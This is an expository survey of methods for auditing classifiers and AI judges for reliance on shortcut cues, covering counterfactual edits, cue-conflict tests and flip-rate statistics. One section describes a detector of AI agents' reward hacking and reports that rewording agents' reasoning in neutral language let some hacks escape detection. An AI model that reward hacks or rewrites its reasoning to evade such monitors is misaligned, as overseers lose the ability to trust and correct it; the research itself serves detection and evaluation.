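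A more direct leak occurs when the trace states a verdict that determines the label. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) asked language models whether any assignment of true and false values would satisfy a given logical formula. When a formula has no solution, every trace that concludes "satisfiable" is wrong, so a failure detector can classify the trace from its conclusion without using the reasoning.

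Sourav and Balwani sorted the sentences by function, such as checking an assignment or looking for a contradiction, and tested whether these patterns distinguished wrong traces from right ones. They controlled for the leak in two ways:

| Model | AUC without answer-related features | AUC from sentences before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.800 | 0.507 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.795 | 0.570 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.905 | 0.569 |

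Sourav and Balwani take the middle column as evidence that the difference lies in how the models organise their reasoning. The last column makes this less convincing. Dropping features leaves the end of the trace in place, so the remaining features can still reveal the verdict. For example, a model that calls a formula satisfiable is likely to write out the assignment that supposedly satisfies it. Cutting the trace off before the answer is the stricter control, and it removed most of the signal. They also note that the features can explain these failures only after the fact.

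### A predictive cue may go unused

Success on restricted input shows that a cue exists but, as Xu and Gao note, not that a model given the full input uses it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes a 2022 test by Srikanth and Rudinger, who used edited examples to check whether NLI models trained on both sentences rely on the hypothesis alone. According to the title of their paper, the models "can ignore context, but they don't".

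A restricted-input test that reveals no cue is inconclusive too. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) warns that a dataset can contain cues even if performance on part of the input is near chance. It cites *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng et al., 2019), which shows how a trivial pattern can be visible only in the full input. In one of its examples, several hypotheses state that a boy is crying. Some are entailments and some are contradictions, so the hypothesis alone doesn't determine the label. But the premises of the contradictions all contain the word "camera", and those of the entailments don't. A classifier could combine "crying" with "camera" to label all these examples correctly without comparing what the sentences mean.

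The same thing could happen at the end of a trace. Suppose two models each write half of the solutions in a dataset, and a benchmark builder creates faulty versions by swapping in a wrong last step from the other model. Each model's style is equally common in sound and faulty solutions, both in the last step and in the earlier steps, so a predictor given only one of these parts learns nothing from style. A predictor given both could detect the change of style and identify every faulty solution. An auditor should therefore test combinations of parts as well as single ones.

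### Removing part of the input from a trained detector

An auditor can remove the suspect part of a finished classifier's input instead of training a new predictor. Belenky and colleagues did this with their main reward-hacking detector, a small neural network that received both the agent's actions and its written reasoning. They split the data by task. The figures below include the share of hacks caught at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest runs.

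| Detector and input | AUC | Hacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with reasoning | 0.9467 | 83% |
| Trained with reasoning, tested without it | 0.6213 | 9% |
| Trained and tested without reasoning | 0.7631 | 23% |

The fall from 0.9467 to 0.6213 shows that the detector depends on the reasoning text, but not which features of the text it uses. It could be using statements of a plan to cheat, references to the cheating instruction that survived the filter, or the style of the language model that rewrote the messages. The dataset's description mentions this rewriting only for hacked runs, so style could distinguish them from the other runs. How well the detector would work elsewhere depends on which of these features it uses.

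Part of the fall may also come from unfamiliar input, because the detector's training data included no runs without reasoning. Retraining on such runs recovered 0.14 of the lost 0.33. Belenky and colleagues conclude that actions carry a real but weak signal. This may understate the signal, because the language-model judges in the original Terminal-Wrench evaluation averaged an AUC of 0.9168 on runs without reasoning, although the honest runs in that evaluation were easier.

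Removing or shuffling the markers that separate commands from messages changed the AUC by at most 0.005, so formatting hardly matters. In another experiment, a language model rewrote the reasoning from 30 correctly detected hacks in neutral technical language and left the commands unchanged. Seven of the 30 then escaped detection, and the average estimated probability of a hack fell from 0.89 to 0.62. The wording therefore matters, but the experiment doesn't show whether the classifier responds to stated intentions or style, because the rewrite changed both.

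### Automating the search

All of these audits depended on someone suspecting the right part of the input. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both finding the cues and checking whether a text classifier uses them. Their main test used MNLI, a large NLI dataset, and two language models trained on it, BERT and RoBERTa.

1. **Proposing patterns.** A language model receives batches of training examples without labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. From 5,000 examples it produced 625 candidates, and 172 remained after the removal of duplicates and faulty code.
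2. **Replicating the statistics.** The program runs every pattern on every example and tests its association with each label on one part of the data, correcting for the number of tests. The association must then reappear on the other part. Further filters remove patterns that are almost universal for a label or too weakly predictive, and the program keeps the ten best.
3. **Screening on conflict examples.** The pattern stays if the trained model chooses the associated label more often on these examples, where that label is wrong, than on examples without the pattern. All ten passed for both models.
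4. **Editing.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. A pattern counts as used if the edit lowers the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Both relied on word overlap between premise and hypothesis as a sign of entailment, and on negation words in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction. Three contradiction patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa, which analyzing the dataset alone could not have shown.

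The pattern most strongly associated with its label failed the editing test on both models. It combined "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis, and it multiplied the odds of contradiction by ten. Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model uses the pattern. But their table lists an average drop of 7.4 points after its removal, a larger drop than for two of the patterns that passed on BERT. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm the effect.

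The pipeline also can't distinguish cues from content. On film reviews, it found sentiment words such as "superb" and "worst", but removing them while preserving the sentiment left the predictions almost unchanged. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result, because such words express what the task measures. In a dataset of toxic comments, though, derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any pattern. The pipeline classed them as a spurious feature, even though they are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic.

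Many endpoint features suit this approach, since checks such as "the last line contains a number" or "the trace has more than 12 steps" take one line of code. Shifts in topic or style are much harder to express in code. In one part of RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected AI responses, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this could mean either that there was no surface cue or that there was one their code couldn't express.

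In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 6 failed to preserve the correct label. When several patterns occurred in the same example, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

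## Editing cues in images and text

Once an auditor suspects that a classifier relies on a cue, they copy each example and change the cue while keeping the content intact. Testers of image and text classifiers mostly use five kinds of edit, all of which should leave the correct label unchanged.

| Edit | What happens to the cue | What has to stay fixed | Classic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Another value of the same kind replaces it | Everything else | A different name on the same résumé |
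| Conflict | It takes the value that goes with another label | The content | A cat's outline with an elephant's skin |
| Removal | The tester deletes, blurs or covers it | The content, still recognisable | An object without its background |
| Rewording | The tester rewrites the passage that carries it | The meaning | A claim without its "did not" |
| Regeneration | A generative model produces the example again with one feature altered | Every other feature | The same face with higher eyebrows |

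A conflict edit swaps in a value that points to a particular wrong label, so the output also shows whether the classifier followed the cue or made some other mistake.

### Names and identities

The best-known swap comes from economics. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, randomly giving each a typically white or Black name. Résumés with white names received about 50% more callbacks.

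Fairness tests apply the same method to classifiers. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* says a prediction should not change when someone alters a protected attribute, such as race or gender. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2019) described toxicity classifiers that rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless. A program can easily make such swaps by finding and replacing one word. But the word sometimes affects the correct label. An insult that depends on a stereotype about one group may be harmless nonsense about another, in which case the toxicity score should change.

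*Beyond Accuracy* (2020), by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, turned this kind of test into a general tool called CheckList. A tester lists the abilities a language system should have, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. The first kind is a simple case with a known answer. The second is an invariance test, such as replacing one place name with another in a message to an airline, which shouldn't change the predicted sentiment. The third tests the direction of a change. For example, adding a complaint to the message shouldn't make the predicted sentiment more positive. Templates with blanks turn each idea into hundreds of examples. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

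### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

Swaps are harder in images, where the cue may not have clear edges, as with the hospital cue in chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the combined patients from these two systems by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

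A neural network identified the hospital from the image almost perfectly, with 12 errors on 22,062 NIH images and 2 on 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Covering the token would still have left the hospital identifiable. In NIH images divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

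Zech and colleagues resampled the training X-rays instead of editing them. In some training sets the two hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, and in others they had very different rates, but the overall rate stayed the same. They then tested each model on new images from the same two hospitals and from a third.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, third hospital |
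|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models did at the hospitals where they were trained and the worse they did elsewhere. This is good evidence that the models learned to use the hospital to predict the diagnosis, but it doesn't identify which marks they used to recognize the hospital.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested networks trained on COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays from different sources, each with its own style of left-right marker. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. Adding a marker typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and adding one typical of the negative source lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had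 significantly less effect, so the networks were responding to the markers and not just to the pasting. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

### Backgrounds

Photographs of objects have a similar problem, since cows tend to appear in fields and boats on water. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. They cut out the objects and pasted each onto a background from another photograph, either of the same class or of a random one.

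The same-class version is needed because cutting and pasting harms recognition by itself. One network was right on 96.2% of the original images, 82.3% of those with a same-class background and 76.3% of those with a random background. The background's class therefore accounts for only 6 of the roughly 20 percentage points lost between the original images and those with random backgrounds. Across the networks trained on ImageNet, the gap between the two pasted versions was 6 to 14 points. Some backgrounds have a larger effect than these averages suggest. For 87.5% of objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network output the background's class.

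Newer models still respond to backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on objects pasted onto 1,137 backgrounds, from which they had first erased the original object. Instead of treating each background as matching or not, they measured how far apart the classes of object and background were, using the average of ten trained classifiers' internal representations of the classes. From the closest pairs to the most distant, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points. The fall occurred in every model, including CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. (These figures are not comparable with the 2020 ones, because the models had to choose among 1,000 classes instead of nine.)

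With the object erased, six representative models still identified its exact class from the background alone 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Contrary to the general trend, accuracy rose with distance on a minority of backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones. Measuring distance by a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings produced a different curve.

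### Texture against shape

The most influential conflict edit tested whether image classifiers recognise objects by texture or by shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first tried removing texture by reducing objects to silhouettes or outlines. Convolutional networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers of the time, did badly on these images. But the networks had not been trained on silhouettes, so the unfamiliar style could have caused the errors.

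The team therefore made natural-looking images with contradictory cues. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to combine 160 photographs of objects with 48 of textures such as elephant skin. This produced 1,280 images across 16 categories. All four networks had correctly classified every source image, so they could recognise each cue by itself. People saw the same images, with instructions that favoured neither answer.

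When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. Training ResNet-50 on images whose textures came from random paintings raised its rate of shape choices from 22% to 81%, so the preference depended heavily on the training data.

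Later work has weakened the conclusion that CNNs rely mainly on texture. In the conflict images, the texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives it more area. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that erasing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores, without any retraining, as much as training on stylised images did.

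In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) returned to removing cues. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each classifier kept.

| Classifier | Texture smoothed | 6 × 6 grid shuffled |
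|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | – | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | – | 65% |
| People | – | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older network relied mostly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this dependence. By their own measures, however, shuffling was the stronger edit. It left less than a fifth of the shape, while the filter left about half of the texture. The 80% result therefore shows that ResNet-50 can work without fine texture, but comparing it with the 28% exaggerates how much more the network depends on shape.

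A cue-conflict experiment shows which cue a classifier follows when two cues disagree, whereas removing a cue shows whether the classifier can do without it. A network could follow texture whenever texture and shape disagree, yet still recognise most objects in images with the texture smoothed away.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the original conflict images are hard to recognise. When CNNs could choose any ImageNet label, they named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. Shape preference does not reflect this because it is a ratio, so a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues built a replacement benchmark that presents each cue in its pure form, using ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that they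 recognise mainly by texture. CNNs recognised 46% of these shapes and 63% of these textures. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old benchmark and 0.49 on the new one.

The difference of 0.28 doesn't measure the error in the old figure, because the images, the categories and the scoring formula all changed. A test of pure cues also measures how well a network can use each cue, which may differ from what it does when they compete. For newer models, though, the evidence mostly points towards shape. The image models OpenCLIP and DINOv2 had a shape bias on the new benchmark in every version tested. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), which used conflict images, also found that training with language shifted models from texture towards shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that, in models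 that answer questions about images, the wording of the prompt can steer the bias in either direction without much effect on accuracy.

### Four test sets from one cue

Conflict and removal are most informative together. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid an artificial texture over photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of object. Each class had its own texture. During training, the texture matched the object with probability p, which the team varied from 0.1 (no information about the label) to 1 (a perfect cue). They then tested the classifiers on four sets of images:

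- Matched images, where object and texture agree as they did in training.
- Conflict images, where the texture belongs to a different class.
- Texture-suppressed images, which show the object without the overlay.
- Object-suppressed images, which mix 10% of a blurred, faint object with 90% texture.

The classifiers here were probes, trained on raw pixels or on the fixed internal features of six existing networks. The figures are averages over all seven.

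| Result | p = 0.1 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched: names the object | 57.9% | 91.3% | 100% |
| Conflict: names the object | 56.9% | 44.9% | 11.4% |
| Conflict: names the texture's class | 4.9% | 29.3% | 85.5% |
| Texture suppressed: names the object | 65.9% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Object suppressed: names the texture's class | 10.7% | 48.0% | 83.7% |

The first column shows probes with little or no reliance on the texture. They were wrong on 43.1% of conflict images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the probes would choose the texture's class 4.8% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. Their accuracy was 65.9% without the overlay and 56.9% with it, so the overlay made objects harder to see even for probes that didn't follow it. An auditor who only compared accuracy before and after removal would mistake that nine-point difference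 for reliance.

In the last column, the probes recognised 35.6% of objects when the texture was absent but only 11.4% when it indicated a different class. They had learned something about the objects, but the texture overrode it. Both test sets were needed to show this, because the conflict set alone would have made the probes seem almost unable to recognise the objects, and the removal set would not have shown which classes they wrongly predicted.

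Park and colleagues also found two conditions in which probes on the same vision transformer had nearly identical matched accuracy, 89.4% and 89.1%. On conflict images, the probe trained on textures that matched half of the time was right 72.5% of the time, while the probe trained on degraded images with a perfectly predictive texture was right 3.7% of the time. Degrading the images did not prevent the shortcut.

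A good result on these sets applies only to the classifier as tested. Whole networks trained with p = 0.1 had a conflict accuracy of 30.5%, which fell to 4.7% after one more pass through training data dominated by the shortcut. The overlay is also artificial, and the object-suppressed images are only approximate because CIFAR-10 has no outlines for separating objects from backgrounds.

### A claim and its evidence

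In text, the content often depends on how two passages relate, and an editor can change either one. Fact verification is a convenient example. A classifier receives a claim and a piece of evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, examined FEVER, a popular dataset for this task. The people who wrote its false claims often did so by negating true ones. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in claims that the evidence refutes. A classifier that received only the claims was right 61.7% of the time, when always choosing one of the three labels would give 33.3%. (The third label is for insufficient evidence.)

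To test whether a classifier relies on "did not", a tester can start with one of the pairs that Schuster and colleagues list. In the table below, the first and third rows follow their example closely, and the second is a rewording for illustration.

| Version | Claim | Evidence | Correct label | Label from a classifier that only looks for "did not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | He was the Lakers' point guard for 13 seasons. | refutes | refutes |
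| Invariance copy | Magic Johnson spent his whole career with teams other than the Lakers. | (as in the original) | refutes | supports |
| Sensitivity partner | (as in the original) | He played for the Giants and no other team. | supports | refutes |

The invariance copy removes the cue and keeps the meaning. The sensitivity partner keeps the claim word for word, including the cue, and changes the evidence. A classifier that compares the claim with the evidence labels the original, the copy and the partner correctly. The copy has to be worded carefully. "Only ever played for other teams" would have replaced one cue with another, because 86% of the occurrences of "only ever" in the training data are also in refuted claims.

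Schuster and colleagues used the second kind of edit to build a test set. For each of 239 original claim-evidence pairs, they wrote a new claim and new evidence that had the same relation but stated a contrary fact. They also paired the old claim with the new evidence and the new claim with the old evidence, which reverses the label in both cases. Every claim and every piece of evidence therefore appears once in a supported pair and once in a refuted pair, so neither can predict the label by itself. Two annotators checked 285 of the resulting 956 pairs and agreed with the labels 94% of the time.

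The leading system of the time, NSMN, was right on 81.8% of supported and refuted claims in the ordinary data and 58.7% of the newly written pairs. BERT fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. NSMN was still using some of the evidence, even though its score on the new pairs was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The original pairs were all ones that NSMN had classified correctly. A classifier that used only the claim and got an original pair right would get exactly one of the three new pairs right, or 33%, which is considerably lower than NSMN's score.

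Contrast sets apply sensitivity tests more widely. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner and colleagues had experts, often the datasets' creators, make small changes to test examples from ten datasets, usually changing the correct label. Model accuracy was up to 25% lower on the edited examples than on the original tests. A contrast set shows whether a classifier responds correctly to small changes that matter, but a low score doesn't identify the cue the classifier used instead.

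The systems in these studies are now old, but the frontier models that Sun and colleagues tested as graders in 2026 had a similar weakness on conflict examples.

### Edits by generative models

Writing examples by hand limits the size of a test, and some visual features are hard to edit by hand. Generative models can write the examples and edit the features. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) uses them to repaint parts of photographs and separate objects that usually appear together. This tests whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, report an object because its usual companion is present. *RoentMod* (2025) adds signs of disease to real chest X-rays. This provides a sensitivity test to complement the marker swap, since a diagnostic model should respond to the new disease and ignore a new marker.

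Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used image generators and code to make small changes to familiar things, such as adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo. People reviewed the images and rejected unclear ones. The cue is the familiar subject, which suggests the usual number, and the content is the number visible in the image. Five vision-language models that were among the leading ones in 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, counted correctly on every unmodified image in a preliminary check. On the altered images, they were right 17.05% of the time on average, and 75.7% of their answers were the usual number. Covering the background raised accuracy by 21 points, which is evidence that the surroundings helped trigger the usual answer. All five models have since been superseded.

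In all of these cases, a person had to choose which feature to change. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* presents Detect, a program that searches for the features itself. Detect uses StyleGAN, an image generator with thousands of numerical settings (9,088 in the version for faces). Each setting usually controls one visible property, such as pose, lighting or eyebrow shape. For a classifier that detects eyeglasses, Detect works as follows.

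1. StyleGAN generates a face and the classifier scores it.
2. Detect calculates how strongly each setting affects the score and keeps the most influential ones.
3. It changes one of these settings at a time, in the direction that should lower the score, and records every change that reduces the score by more than 40%.
4. A vision-language model compares the two faces, with the altered area marked, and judges whether the glasses themselves changed.
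5. If they did, the setting is relevant, and Detect adjusts it further to find where the classifier's label changes. If they didn't, the setting is spurious, because the score should have stayed about the same.

The program compared two classifiers with similar accuracy on eyeglasses, a ResNet-50 (99.70%) and a vision transformer called SWAG (99.17%). Of the settings that strongly affected ResNet-50, 65% were relevant, compared with 41% for SWAG, a difference that ordinary accuracy did not show. The spurious settings included eyebrow height and clothing for ResNet-50, and face width and lighting for SWAG.

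The percentages describe the weak points that the search found, so they don't estimate how often eyebrows or lighting cause mistakes on ordinary photographs. The settings also don't fully separate the features, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 1 means that each setting controls exactly one property. When an edit clearly changes the glasses and slightly changes the eyebrows, Detect counts it as relevant and ignores the eyebrows. Of the 60 settings for SWAG, 39 count as relevant and 56 as spurious, so at least 35 must be in both groups. The same adjustment apparently changed the glasses in some faces and something else in others.

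## Measuring how the classifier responds

After running a classifier on every input and its edited copy, an auditor can summarise the pairs of outputs with five measures. In the formulas below, x is the original input, x′ is the edited copy, and y is the correct label, which the edit should leave unchanged. The classifier outputs a label f(x) and sometimes a score s(x). The cue points to the label c(x).

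| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | share of pairs with f(x′) ≠ f(x) | How often does the label change? |
| Mean score shift | average of s(x′) − s(x) | How far does the score move, and in which direction? |
| Accuracy change | share with f(x′) = y, minus share with f(x) = y | Does the edit make the classifier less accurate? |
| Cue-following rate | among pairs with f(x) = c(x) and c(x′) ≠ c(x), the share with f(x′) = c(x′) | Does the answer move with the cue? |
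| Residual accuracy | among inputs with c(x) ≠ y, the share with f(x) = y | Is the classifier right where the cue is wrong? |

These measures can disagree. If an edit changes 60 of 400 verdicts, 30 from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, the flip rate is 15% but the accuracy change is zero. The mean shift can be large while the flip rate is zero if no score crosses the threshold. Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel in the mean. When half of the edits replace right answers with wrong ones and half do the reverse, the auditor should reverse the sign of the shifts for one half before averaging.

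The flip rate compares the classifier with itself. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) points out that it measures how stable a judge's decisions are, not whether they are correct.

Residual accuracy is accuracy on conflict examples, so measuring it requires no editing. Xu and Gao recommend reporting it together with gains (the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right and a cue-only predictor gets wrong) and losses (the reverse). Gains minus losses equals the difference in overall accuracy between the two. On the thousand traces from the first section, the step reader's residual accuracy is 90%, but its gains and losses are 90 traces each, so its overall accuracy is the same as the answer reader's. Residual accuracy is nearly useless when a cue is almost perfect, because there are so few conflict examples. ALFAgent has a single exception to the stopping rule, so residual accuracy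 there can only be 0% or 100%.

### Depending on a cue without following it

Suppose a judge has learned to mark the step where an agent's reasoning stops as the error. In one run, the error and the end of the reasoning are both at step 12. The auditor adds reasoning to later steps so that the reasoning ends at step 30. If the judge follows this cue, it will mark step 30. But it might mark step 19 instead, perhaps because the added text doesn't look like the endings in its training data. Its cue-following rate would then be zero, even though moving the cue caused the mistake.

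An audit needs to report the change in accuracy alongside the cue-following rate, because the rate alone can miss a large effect. In Xu and Gao's audit, fine-tuned judges moved at most 8.4% of their answers to the cue's new position but lost 31 to 99 percentage points of accuracy. Some of that loss could come from the distraction of extra text, so the auditor also needs a baseline that cannot detect the cue, like the one in Xu and Gao's audit, which lost 9 points.

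The distinction disappears when there are only two labels, because a classifier that first chose the cue's label can only switch to the label the cue now points to. The problem arises in tasks with many possible answers, such as finding the faulty step among 30.

The cue-following rate also excludes every input for which the classifier did not initially choose the cue's label. The auditor should report the counts along with the rate, because a rate of 75% means little if it is three cases out of four.

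### A worked example with 400 inputs

An auditor makes two copies of each of 400 inputs, one with a cue edit and one with a sham edit, which shows how often the classifier responds to editing as such. The results are:

| | Sham edit flips the label | Sham edit does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue edit flips the label | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Cue edit does not | 12 | 328 | 340 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

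The flip rates are 60/400 = 15% for the cue edit and 20/400 = 5% for the sham, an excess of 10 percentage points. Write a for the 52 inputs that only the cue edit flips, b for the 12 that only the sham flips, and n for the 400 inputs. The standard error of the excess is

√(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n = √60 / 400 ≈ 1.94 points.

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, or about 6 to 14 points.

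McNemar's test checks whether an excess this large could be chance. If the edits were equally likely to flip a label, the 64 inputs on which they differ should split roughly 32 to 32. The statistic is

(a − b)² / (a + b) = 40² / 64 = 25,

far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The 8 inputs that both edits flip and the 328 that neither flips do not affect it.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends pairing results wherever two sets come from the same questions, because this lowers the standard error when the results are positively correlated. Here pairing reduces the standard error only slightly, because few inputs flip under both edits. Treating the two flip rates as if they came from different inputs would give a standard error of 2.09 points.

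An auditor can also apply McNemar's test to the verdicts before and after the cue edit, but this detects only a net shift in one direction. If 30 of the 60 flips go from "valid" to "faulty" and 30 go the other way, the statistic is zero despite a flip rate of 15%. The test is still useful when every edit pushes verdicts in the same direction, such as when all the edits replace right answers with wrong ones.

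### Noise between runs

Some classifiers change their verdicts even when the input stays the same. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 1, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a mean flip rate of 13.6% when judges evaluated each question once. Some randomness often remains at temperature 0, although that setting should remove it. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Ayyagari ran four judges ten times at temperature 0 on identical comparisons of AI responses. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5% to 10%. The flips were concentrated in close cases. Ayyagari advises at least five runs per judge.

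A natural correction is to subtract the flip rate between identical runs from the raw rate. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) did this after rewording the safety policy that judges apply to an agent's actions. Three annotators had to agree that each rewording preserved the policy's meaning. Adding the other two columns gives the raw rates below.

| Judge | Raw flip rate | Flip rate between identical runs | Excess |
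|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.9% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.3% | 0.7% | 3.6% |

Going by raw flips, GPT-5.4-mini seems almost twice as sensitive to wording as Claude Haiku 4.5. After the correction, its excess is less than a third as large and not statistically significant.

Subtracting the disagreement rate between repeat runs can understate a cue's effect when the judge is close to undecided. Suppose a judge calls a trace valid 60% of the time before the cue edit and 55% of the time afterwards. Two runs on the original disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), while a run on the original and a run on the edited copy disagree 49% of the time (0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55). The excess flip rate is therefore one point, although the edit changed the probability of "valid" by five points. Running each version several times and comparing the shares of "valid" verdicts works better,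 because it measures the mean score shift. If the model's provider reveals the probabilities of the possible verdicts, and the judge answers without reasoning first, the auditor can compare those probabilities directly.

More runs help only up to a point, because some of the variance comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third and answering it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test. In the 60% and 55% case, a judge that always gave its more likely verdict would output "valid" both times, and the effect would disappear.

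The test also needs a rule for handling unusable outputs. Weng and colleagues found an excess of 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash when they left out replies their program couldn't read, and 26.6% when they counted those replies as flips.

### Related inputs and multiple cues

The calculation for the 400 inputs assumes that they are independent. Test sets for graders often contain several traces of the same task, and a task that confuses a grader once is likely to do so again. The usual remedy is to treat the task as the unit of analysis. For a paired comparison, let d be the difference on one input (1 if only the cue edit flips it, −1 if only the sham does, 0 otherwise) and d̄ the average over all n inputs. To estimate the standard error of d̄, the auditor sums d − d̄ within each task, squares each task's sum, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. The auditor can also resample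 whole tasks many times and see how much the result varies. Xu and Gao did this with their 311 ALFAgent runs, which came from only 119 tasks.

Miller found that the correction roughly tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage, but increased it by only 10% on another. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked models each question in six wordings and found that the correlation between wordings multiplied the variance by up to three. If the variance tripled for the 400 inputs, the interval would widen from 6–14 points to about 3–17.

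Testing more cues raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests 20 harmless cues at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one significant result, if the tests are independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, offers two standard corrections. Holm's procedure controls the chance of any false alarm. With 20 cues, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the cues it flags, which suits a first screening. Both have to cover every cue the auditor tested, including those with no significant result.

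### "No significant change" is not invariance

A test with too few examples can miss a real change, so *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) separates detecting a difference from certifying that any difference is too small to matter. To certify this, the auditor sets a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin, to check that the true difference lies inside it. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must fit entirely within the margin.

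The table applies a margin of 5 points to four imaginary tests, beginning with the worked example.

| Inputs | Only cue edit flips | Only sham flips | Excess (90% interval), points | McNemar | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 52 | 12 | 10 (6.8 to 13.2) | 25.0 | Reliance beyond the margin |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 4 (−1.2 to 9.2) | 1.6 | Inconclusive |
| 400 | 14 | 8 | 1.5 (−0.4 to 3.4) | 1.6 | Equivalent within 5 points |
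| 4,000 | 140 | 80 | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.1) | 16.4 | A real effect, but within 5 points |

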